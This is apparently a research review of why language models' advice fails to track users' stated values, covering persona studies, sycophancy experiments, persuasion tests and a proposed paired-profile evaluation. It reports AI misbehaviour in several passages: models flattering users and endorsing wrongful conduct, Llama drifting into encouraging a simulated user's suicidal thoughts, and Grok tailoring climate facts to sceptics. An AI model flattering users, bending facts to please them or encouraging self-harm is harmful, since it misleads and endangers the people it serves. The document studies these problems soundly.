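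| Training gives the model a strong default | One option has a large lead | Stronger steering |
| Training sets a separate rule for advice | The model doesn't report the winning option | Asking for the same judgement in another form |
| There are few options | Many profiles favour the same option | Offering more options |
| The facts settle the matter | One option has a large lead and deserves it | Only new facts |

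### Does the model notice the value?

A questionnaire item more or less names the value it measures, while a request for advice seldom does. Song and colleagues found that models could usually tell what a questionnaire item measured but hardly ever what a ready-made reply expressed. To check this without relying on the models' judgement, they used a sentence encoder, a program that places texts with similar meanings close together, to match each text with the nearest definition of a value or personality trait. The matches were correct for 77% to 81% of the questionnaire items and for 11% to 26% of the replies. The cues are therefore in the wording of the items, and models can pick them up without having memorized the questionnaires.

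However, models can identify the values in a dilemma when asked to. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's selection method relies on a language model to do this. Their stories were written around a conflict between two values, which makes the task easier, but the result suggests that recognizing values is less of a problem for models than using them unprompted when giving advice.

This explanation fits the financial results well, because the households' risk answers stated the relevant preference outright and the advice changed a lot. It can't explain why Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse mostly gave no verdict on Pradhan and colleagues' policy questions, even though the user had already stated an opinion on the exact question. It also fits the results from Song and colleagues' personas poorly, because the scores for the replies clearly changed. They should have barely changed if the models had failed to connect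 the personas with the requests.

### Does a long profile bury the relevant values?

In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment, advice fit users better when the prompt included only the relevant values, as expected if irrelevant values interfere. But the full profile already achieved about two thirds of the improvement on Llama and Qwen, and about half on Gemini. Results were similar on a second measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how strongly the reply and the user's profile emphasize each value, with 0 for a perfect match. On Llama, the full profile lowered it from 0.176 to 0.152, and selecting values lowered it to 0.141.

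Burying the relevant values in a long prompt can explain only part of the shortfall, and perhaps very little of it. Most of the advantage of selecting values disappeared when the researchers stopped telling the model which values to give less weight. The two prompts also differed in more than length, because the one with selected values explicitly told the model to fit its recommendations to those values.

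A short profile doesn't guarantee well-fitted advice either. The profiles of Japanese voters who stated a single opinion contained nothing else that could obscure it, yet the models still favoured one of several suitable parties. Opinions are more likely to have been obscured in the Dutch profiles, which contained many of them.

### How strong is the default assistant?

A model's usual advice may come from the character that developers train it to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles and asked 240 questions, then averaged the activations for each role and computed the directions along which the roles differed most.

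In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' ordinary replies were about 3% of the way in from the consultant end. On the other nine directions the researchers examined, they were at least 27% of the way in. The traits closest to the default included "calm" and "moderate" for Gemma, and "patient" and "diplomatic" for Llama. These traits suit an adviser, but they could also lead the models to recommend a middle course whatever the user's values.

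The results also suggest why some role personas have little effect. When Lu and colleagues told a model to be a lawyer or a researcher, it typically took on the role but still described itself as an AI. Steering the models slightly away from the default end made them more likely to take on the role completely. A "tough career coach" setting in a product might therefore change the assistant's stated role and little else. These tests measured identity, though, and a model can call itself an AI while giving quite different advice.

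Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to their default, and they found that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users often drew models away from it. In one such conversation, Llama moved steadily away from its default and ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Short tests may therefore overstate how closely models keep to their default in the long, personal conversations in which people ask for advice. A model that moves away from its default doesn't necessarily move toward the user's values.

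Assistant training seems to give different models a common tendency in how they reply to users. When Song and colleagues compared four models before and after this training, the models' replies shifted in broadly similar ways, with an average cosine of 0.78 between the shifts. It is less clear that this tendency is prosocial, meaning that it favours care for others. Questionnaire scores for prosocial values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but scores from replies to users rose in only seven and fell in five.

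The difficulty of serving users who put power first is better evidence for a prosocial default. The logic scores in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's tests may be further evidence. With selected values in the prompt, the scores averaged 3.68 out of 5 for users with self-focused priorities and 3.86 for users with socially focused ones. Adding activation steering lowered the self-focused average to 2.78. Steering against a strong default might well make replies less coherent, but the AI judge may instead have given lower scores because of the values the replies expressed.

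A strong default also can't explain why opposite personas shifted the replies in the same direction in Song and colleagues' test. A strong default should have made the shifts smaller but kept them in opposite directions.

### Similar text and the same advice

If most models share a default, their answers should resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted the replies into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured their similarity, with identical texts scoring 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its replies was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

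These figures look extreme next to the scores of 0.1 to 0.2 for replies to unrelated requests, but Jiang and colleagues offer that comparison only as a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, with pairs of replies that answered the same request but expressed different ideas. Half of these pairs scored above roughly 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real, but much of it comes from answering the same question.

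Like word overlap, such scores don't reliably show whether a recommendation has changed. For example, "Take the post and hire help for your father" and "Turn down the post and help your father" could score as nearly the same reply.

Labelling the content is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time and had another model record what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies, and other comparisons included sculptors, pickpockets and candles. Some replies gave several metaphors, and among those that gave only one, the river's share rose to 85%. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, but the pattern resembles the voting advice, in which a few parties dominated and others appeared occasionally. The rise to 85% also suggests that asking for exactly one recommendation can make advice look more uniform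 than asking for a shortlist.

Changing the prompt reliably made the replies more varied, as Schaeffer and colleagues also found, so models can give answers other than the dominant one. Variety alone wouldn't help a voter, though, because a chatbot could produce it by naming parties at random.

### Is there a separate rule for advice?

A model may also handle requests for advice differently from other requests. The best evidence comes from Pradhan and colleagues' study, where Muse took clear positions when forced to choose but left them out of its policy advice. This can't be explained by values going unnoticed or being buried in a long profile, because the prompt contained just one opinion, and it was about the question at issue. But a rule for advice doesn't always make advice generic. Ministral mostly supported whatever the user already thought, so it seems to have the opposite rule.

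Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025) found in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* that models were inconsistently cautious about sensitive subjects. One might expect more consistency if developers had trained them to withhold verdicts on such subjects. The researchers asked seven models 23 questions about basic human rights, such as whether people from a given country should have the right to return to it, repeating each for 205 national and ethnic groups. They counted a reply as hedging if it brought in an opposing view without firmly refuting it, and as non-affirming if it never amounted to "yes".

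Hedging and failing to affirm a right often did not occur together. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups but failed to affirm a right for only 2.4%, so its hedged answers mostly affirmed the right and then added the other side. GPT-4.1 Mini hedged for 3.4% and failed to affirm for 11.1%. Counting only failures to affirm would make Gemini look more forthright, even though its answers included many more objections.

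In four of the seven models, hedging depended on which group the question named. The statistical evidence was strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fairly weak for the other three. The models hedged most about the right to take part in elections, and none hedged about slavery or torture. Adding "Given their history" to the question increased hedging in every model, though the phrase added no facts.

These questions had an expected answer and no user profile, so they don't test advice. But they suggest a possible problem for value steering, because a user profile is also added context, and a detailed political one might make a model more cautious instead of better informed. Two users could then both get a list of arguments, when each would have got a recommendation if they had said less. In the American voting test, however, models abstained less when the user's leaning was clearer, so the effect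 may depend on the subject.

Training a model's character may not change its advice at all. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, notes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a developer's general observation and doesn't concern users' values in particular. Still, if character training works this way, a company could train a model toward certain values and see the change in its questionnaire answers, but see little change in its advice about jobs or families.

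### When one option suits many people

Even a perfect adviser would give some users the same advice. If users' values are equally likely to favour either of two options, two randomly chosen users should get the same recommendation half the time. With 15 equally popular parties, this should happen one time in 15. Researchers therefore need to compare the sameness they find with what perfect matching would produce. The Dutch result is poor by that standard, because the two favoured parties came first about four times as often as they should have.

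Shifts in advice are easier to see when the answer options are more finely graded. The change in financial advice for the households was visible because the recommendation was a percentage. If the question had been whether to own any stocks, the answer would have stayed "yes" through many of the same changes.

Having few options to choose from can't explain why a model rejects the one the user prefers. Pradhan and colleagues asked Qwen whether a small team should run its web service on Kubernetes, a powerful but complicated system for managing software, or on a simpler managed platform. One user favoured Kubernetes and the other favoured the managed platform. Qwen recommended the managed platform at full strength to both, telling the first user that it would challenge their view and the second that their inclination was correct. Grok likewise told both users to require a review before merging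 code.

As with the moral dilemmas, this could be the model's own default or the better-supported answer. Qwen's response cited industry practice, which is a sensible reason if accurate.

Settled facts are a good explanation for why climate answers stayed nearly the same for sceptics and non-sceptics. They also explain much everyday advice well, since few WildChat requests contained a value conflict. They can't explain the Dutch voting advice, because the profiles matched the answers of parties that the chatbots almost never put first. They probably don't explain Poole and Jahanbakhsh's results either, because the researchers removed lopsided dilemmas. However, the researchers used language models to check the dilemmas, and models that share a default might judge a dilemma balanced when most people would find it one-sided, or the reverse.

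### Which experiment would separate the explanations?

The Dutch audit leaves fairly few explanations for generic voting advice. The chatbots had many parties to choose from, the right answer was known, and they did name parties. The remaining explanations are that they strongly favor prominent parties or fail to use most of the opinions in a long profile. On policy, the contrast between forced choices and advice is good evidence that some models have a separate rule for advice. Personal advice is the hardest case to explain. Unnoticed values, buried values and a strong default would all make advice adapt too little, and the existing studies changed several parts of the prompt at once, which makes these causes hard to separate.

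A better experiment would start with dilemmas on which people with opposite priorities really do recommend different options. This would rule out settled facts. Each dilemma would go to the same model with two opposite user profiles, and the researchers would then vary one part of the prompt at a time:

- They would name the values at stake in the request, or leave the model to find them.
- They would add irrelevant values to the profile while keeping the instructions the same.
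- They would strengthen the stated priority in steps, from "slightly more important" to "far more important".
- They would ask for advice, or for a choice between the two options.

The step at which the recommendation flips would show how strongly the model favours its default. If users who put achievement first needed much stronger wording to flip it than users who put caring first, the default would favour caring, at least in those dilemmas. If the recommendation flipped only when the model had to choose, that would suggest the model follows a rule about giving advice, especially if it otherwise gave no verdict.

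The number of replies also matters. With 50 replies per condition, a rise in "go" from 12% to 38% would mean an increase from 6 replies to 19, which would rarely happen by chance. With ten replies per condition, it would mean an increase from about 1 to 4, which could easily happen by chance.

The researchers would also have to combine the changes. Suppose that, in the illustration, naming the values and removing irrelevant ones each add 1.2 points of steering strength. Staying leads by 2 points, so neither change alone would alter the usual recommendation, but together they add 2.4 points and change it to "go". A researcher who tried them separately might dismiss both.

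## What should users be able to change, and how can it be tested?

A developer who knew why a model's advice stays generic could probably make it follow users' values more closely, but whether they should is disputed. Some researchers want models to give different people different answers on contested questions, while others have found that chatbots already agree with people too much.

### Should advice follow the user's values?

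The argument in favour begins with questions that have no single right answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. It calls an answer reasonable if the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree. "Lima" is the correct answer when someone asks for the capital of Peru. For the invented woman choosing between Singapore and her father, going and staying are both reasonable. If a model tells everyone in her position to go, or everyone to stay, it imposes a preference on people who don't share it, and that preference came from its developer's training, perhaps by accident.

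The paper offers more than one remedy. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window (the range of views a society finds acceptable), gives all the reasonable answers instead of choosing one. It would give the woman the case for going and the case for staying, which she could probably have written herself. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user selects. It would tell her whether to go, but if it was wrong about her priorities, its advice would be wrong too, and she might never hear the other side.

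People also ask for advice to find out what they have missed, and an adviser that starts from their existing priorities may not tell them. Someone's current values can also differ from the ones they are trying to live by. A man who wants to work less may still fill in a questionnaire as someone who puts work first. Lang's *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), a philosophical paper on the challenges for personalized AI advisers, discusses this kind of aspiration. A user's ranking doesn't determine what she owes other people, either. The invented woman scores below her own average on caring, but her father needs his medication regardless of her score.

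*Positive Alignment* (2026) would base a model's standards on its role instead of on individual desires. An AI tutor would follow the professional ethics of teaching, and an AI mediator would have to be fair and impartial. By the same reasoning, an AI adviser would have some duties that no user profile could switch off, such as pointing out that the father can't manage his medication alone. This works well for facts and warnings but is less helpful for the verdict, because good human advisers also disagree about when a career should come before a parent.

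### When the adviser agrees too much

The best evidence for the worry about agreement comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first gave 11 models 11,587 texts. Some were ordinary requests for advice, some were posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the rest described harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts.

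Cheng and colleagues report that, overall, models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be in percentage points, because it is the average of the results for the three sets of texts (48, 51 and 47). If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the ordinary requests, compared with 39% for people.

They then tested the effect on 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. On scales from 1 to 7, people who talked to the approving model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its replies as 9% better and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In letters to the other person, 50% of people who got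 approving advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got disapproving advice.

None of the experiments had a neutral adviser, so we can't tell whether the approving model made people more self-righteous or the disapproving one made them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The conflicts in the live conversations also had no known right answer. In an earlier version of the article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some people who became surer of themselves may have been right to. The other two experiments avoid this problem by using invented conflicts based on posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Their effects were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points on how right people felt. All three experiments measured people's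 views immediately afterwards, so they don't show how long the effects last.

Defenders of value-fitted advice can reply that approving of someone's conduct is different from serving their values. If a woman who puts care for others first has shouted at her father, an approving adviser would tell her that she was under strain and did nothing wrong, while an adviser that follows her values would tell her to call him and apologize. The 11 models also had no profile of the user's values, so they agreed excessively by default, and refusing to let users set their values would not stop this.

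Critics can answer that a value setting makes it easier for users to get agreement and harder for them to recognize it. A user who puts independence first could get replies that excuse every broken promise as a healthy choice. If people rate approving replies more highly, a company that adjusts the settings to please users may end up selling a model that gives approving replies. Both concerns seem justified, but they are about how a company builds and tests the setting. A good test can include people who have acted badly by their own standards.

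### How much can a steered model persuade?

A model with chosen values might also change its user's opinions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested this on 1,523 Americans. Each participant considered four policy proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, the researchers randomly assigned the participant to chat with a model for three minutes or not at all, then asked whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

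Some models had instructions to argue the conservative or liberal side. The researchers chose others, which had no such instructions, because their stated opinions on that topic leaned one way. Another model had instructions to present both sides. Participants did not know which kind of model they had.

Aldahoul and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the other answer, so a 50% chance gives odds of 1. The last column applies each ratio to a hypothetical participant who would otherwise be equally likely to give either answer.

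| Model in the chat | Odds of the conservative answer, relative to a balanced chat or no chat | Chance of the conservative answer, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Told to argue the conservative side | 2.16 | 68% |
| Conservative-leaning, no instruction | 0.97 | 49% |
| Liberal-leaning, no instruction | 0.99 | 50% |
| Told to argue the liberal side | 0.65 | 39% |

The odds ratio between the conservative and liberal models was 3.36 times as large with instructions as without them. The instructions increased the average persuasive effect by 10.6 percentage points. This is a smaller increase than readers might expect from the last column, probably because many participants were already nearly certain of their answers.

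Without instructions to argue a side, the models had no detectable effect, and the results rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. This weakens the claim that a fixed default imposes the developer's politics on users. However, the models' leanings may hardly have come up in the conversations. Conversations ended on the side the model leaned toward only 50% of the time, compared with 60% when it was told to argue that side. As with the questionnaires, a model's stated opinions did not closely match what it told users. A default that did appear in recommendations could still influence people.

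The experiment resembles a case where someone other than the user controls the model's values. A campaign, an employer or a developer could instruct a model to favour one side, and users would see an ordinary chatbot. Users who chose the setting themselves would know about it, and it would usually favour views they already held. Participants in the experiment moved less when the model argued against their own party, which hints that a user-chosen setting could be quite effective at reinforcing existing opinions. But the researchers had predicted no such difference and their pilot had pointed the other way, so they want the result replicated first.

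Aldahoul and colleagues measured opinions right after each chat and expect the change to fade within days or weeks, as the effects of campaign advertisements usually do. Some evidence suggests that it can last longer. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a chatbot tried to shift people's moral judgements in five-minute chats. The judgements were still different two weeks later, while neutral chats had no effect.

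### Can a conversation change the user's values?

In their own experiment, Rahman and colleagues used models that were not meant to influence anyone. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people in three real dilemmas. One dilemma was similar to the invented woman's, with a better-paid job in another city and a partner who liked the current city. After writing each piece of advice, participants answered 19 items from the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

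Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything. The instructions named no values.

The researchers averaged each person's ratings on the seven items about openness to change and self-enhancement, then subtracted the average of the ten items about conservation and self-transcendence. A positive score means the person rated personal goals above social ones. Every group's average started slightly below zero, between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversation, the three chatbot groups' scores had risen 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers' scores, and their averages were above zero. This extra rise was 0.37 to 0.51 times the typical spread between people, a modest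 effect but similar to those in experiments designed to change people's values.

The shift came mainly from changes in self-enhancement values such as achievement. Participants did not report caring much less about others in absolute terms. They then worked through a third dilemma without a chatbot, which took about six minutes. After that, Rahman and colleagues could no longer detect a difference between the chatbot groups and the readers.

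Talking also took about four minutes longer than reading, so some of the shift may have come from the extra time to think. The researchers did not record which option people recommended, so it's unclear whether the shift changed anyone's advice, but it did occur when a real user would be deciding. Participants' ratings of the chatbot did not predict who shifted, so a company could not rely on satisfaction surveys to detect such an effect.

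The result matters for any product that learns users' values by talking to them. The chatbot groups' self-enhancement scores rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points compared with the readers' scores. If a user scores +0.9 on caring and +0.5 on achievement, a rise of 0.55 in her achievement score would put achievement above caring. A chatbot that worked out her values at the end of the conversation could then fit its advice to a ranking that the conversation had produced. Asking about her values beforehand, and checking them again on another day, would be safer.

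### What should stay fixed?

The evidence supports letting users set their priorities but not letting them change facts or warnings. A user could decide how much weight her career gets, how much risk she will accept, and whether she wants a verdict or a list of arguments. She could not use the setting to remove a danger from the reply or to make her chances look better than they are. The boundary isn't perfectly clear, because choosing which facts to mention already involves values. For example, ChatGPT suggested automatic voter registration unprompted only to the user with Democratic-style opinions. For a given question, though, people with different values can often agree on a short list of facts that everyone needs.

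*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes how a model could follow a user's values without echoing them. The model would say when the user's view, or its own, is one of several reasonable ones. It would also point out where the user's view conflicts with the evidence or with other reasonable views, and would change its position only when given a reason.

The invented woman might then hear that she should take the post if her career really does come first, that someone who put care first would probably stay, and that her father will need daily help from the day she leaves. The advice should change if she answers that her father matters more to her than the questionnaire suggested, because it depended on that ranking, but not if she merely gets annoyed. This would also help with the undisclosed positions that Pradhan and colleagues found in models' advice, since the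 user could see which part of a recommendation came from her own priorities.

### A test for value settings

A company that sells a value setting should be able to show that the setting changes what the product recommends. One way to test this is to send the same question with two opposed user profiles, several times each, in separate conversations. The researcher then compares pairs of replies from opposed profiles with pairs from separate runs of the same profile.

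Readers record whether each reply makes a recommendation, which option it recommends, and the main reason it gives, without knowing which profile produced the reply. The results in this table are invented.

| What differs between the two replies | Opposed pairs | Identical pairs | Due to the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The option, when both replies recommend one | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| The main reason | 65% | 30% | 35 points |
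| Whether there is a recommendation | 13% | 12% | 1 point |

In this example, the setting mostly changes the reasons given for the recommendations. The recommendations themselves differ in 30% of the opposed pairs, but they would have differed in 22% anyway, so the profile accounts for 8 percentage points. A company that published only the 30% figure would make its setting look nearly four times as effective at changing recommendations as it is.

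The 8 points don't mean that the profile changed 8% of the recommendations. Suppose there are two options, and the model says "go" in a share *p* of its recommendations to the achievement-first user and a share *q* of those to the family-first user. On average, the difference between opposed and identical pairs is then

opposed − identical = (*p* − *q*)²

If the model says "go" to the achievement-first user 99% of the time (*p*) and to the family-first user 70% of the time (*q*), a reply to one disagrees with a reply to the other 0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 30% of the time. Two replies to the same user disagree 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 2% of the time for the achievement-first user and 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 42% of the time for the family-first user, an average of 22%. Disagreement is therefore 8 points higher between users than within the same user, although the share of "go" replies differs by 29 points.

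With many questions, the result is an average of these squares, so very different products can get the same score. A setting that shifts every recommendation by 28 points and one that completely reverses the advice on 8% of questions would both score 8. The second would be useless to most users but would completely change the advice a few of them get. Companies should therefore publish results for each question, or at least for each type of question.

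Squaring also removes the direction of the change. A faulty setting that made the model advise the family-first user to move to Singapore and the achievement-first user to stay home would score as well as a correct one. The test should therefore also report *p* − *q* with its sign. In Song and colleagues' work, opposite personas shifted replies in nearly the same direction, so developers can't assume that a setting will shift advice the right way.

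Small tests will not be informative. The margin of error on the 8 points would be about 12 points either way with 100 pairs of each kind, each from a different question, and about 5 points with 500 pairs of each kind.

Identical runs measure the model's randomness but not its sensitivity to wording. For Mistral, changes in wording affected Political Compass Test results as much as a political label did. A third kind of pair, with the same profile worded in two different ways, would measure this sensitivity. If recommendations differed in 26% of those pairs, only 4 of the 30 percentage points would be due to the values themselves.

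Some test questions should come from users who have acted against their own values, like the woman who shouted at her father. A setting that follows her values should produce criticism of the shouting, while one that only flatters her will produce approval. Without such questions, the test could reward the flattery that worried Cheng and colleagues.

### Facts, warnings and a blind comparison

Before running the test, the researcher should list the essential facts and warnings for each question, then check that every profile receives them. In the Singapore case, both users should be told that the father needs help with meals and medication, and both should get the same estimate of what that help would cost. This check matters because models sometimes adjust facts to the user. In Timoneda's conversations, Grok played down climate change for sceptics.

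Omitted warnings could be rare and still serious, so testing for them requires many replies. If none of 300 replies leaves out a warning, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If a product had a million users asking such questions, up to 10,000 of them could miss a warning.

The last part checks whether users can tell advice written for their own profile from advice written for the opposite profile. Each person sees both replies to the same question and picks the one that suits them better. The researcher first removes phrases such as "since achievement matters so much to you", which would let people recognize their profile without reading the advice. People who guessed would pick the reply written for their profile about 50% of the time. With 200 people making one choice each, the result would need to reach about 57% to be clearly better than guessing. Many products might fail,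 given that readers in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study rated the targeted values only 0.19 points higher in personalized advice.

Passing this test would show that people notice the fitted advice and prefer it, but they might prefer it because it agrees with them. Asking people some months later whether they followed the advice and regret the decision would give better evidence that the advice helps, but it would be slow and expensive.

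### Do the companies' bias tests cover this?

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses a method similar in form to the paired-profile test. It sends a model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair come from opposing political sides, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades whether the two replies are equally helpful and detailed, whether they acknowledge counterarguments, and whether the model refused.

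| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The scores published in April 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 are about the same as those for the older Claude models. Some of the requests reflect how users with different political leanings might ask for help. But the kinds of task Anthropic names, such as essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence, don't include advising a user who has stated their values.

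Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the replies as a check, and it agreed with the original grader on 92% of them. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader could make the same mistake with a polite reply that never reaches a recommendation, which is a good reason for a test of value settings to score abstention separately.

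OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) words a question on each of 100 topics in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model then grades the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3.

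OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so the figure doesn't show how common bias is in replies to political questions.

In OpenAI's test, the political slant of a question may affect the model's tone but should not affect its reasoning, the views it covers or its facts. That is a sensible standard for information about immigration, but when users ask for advice, a value setting should also change the recommendation while leaving the facts the same. It's unclear how the grader would score a reply that tells a conservative user which party best fits their views. The model may cover only one side if the user asks for that, but asking for a recommendation isn't quite the same request.

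| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Paired-profile test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The political side of the request | The slant and emotional tone of the question | The user's stated values |
| What graders score | Quality, counterarguments and refusals | Five kinds of bias | Option, reasons and abstention, plus facts and warnings |
| Ideal result | Equally good help for both sides | The same objectivity for every slant | Recommendations that fit each profile, with the same facts |

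A product that recommended suitable options to everyone but gave careful reasons only to users who put care first would pass a test of recommendations and fail a test of even-handedness. This is a realistic concern because Poole and Jahanbakhsh's AI judge rated advice for self-focused users as less logical. Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions, so outside researchers could add opposing user profiles and score both the recommendations and the quality of the help.
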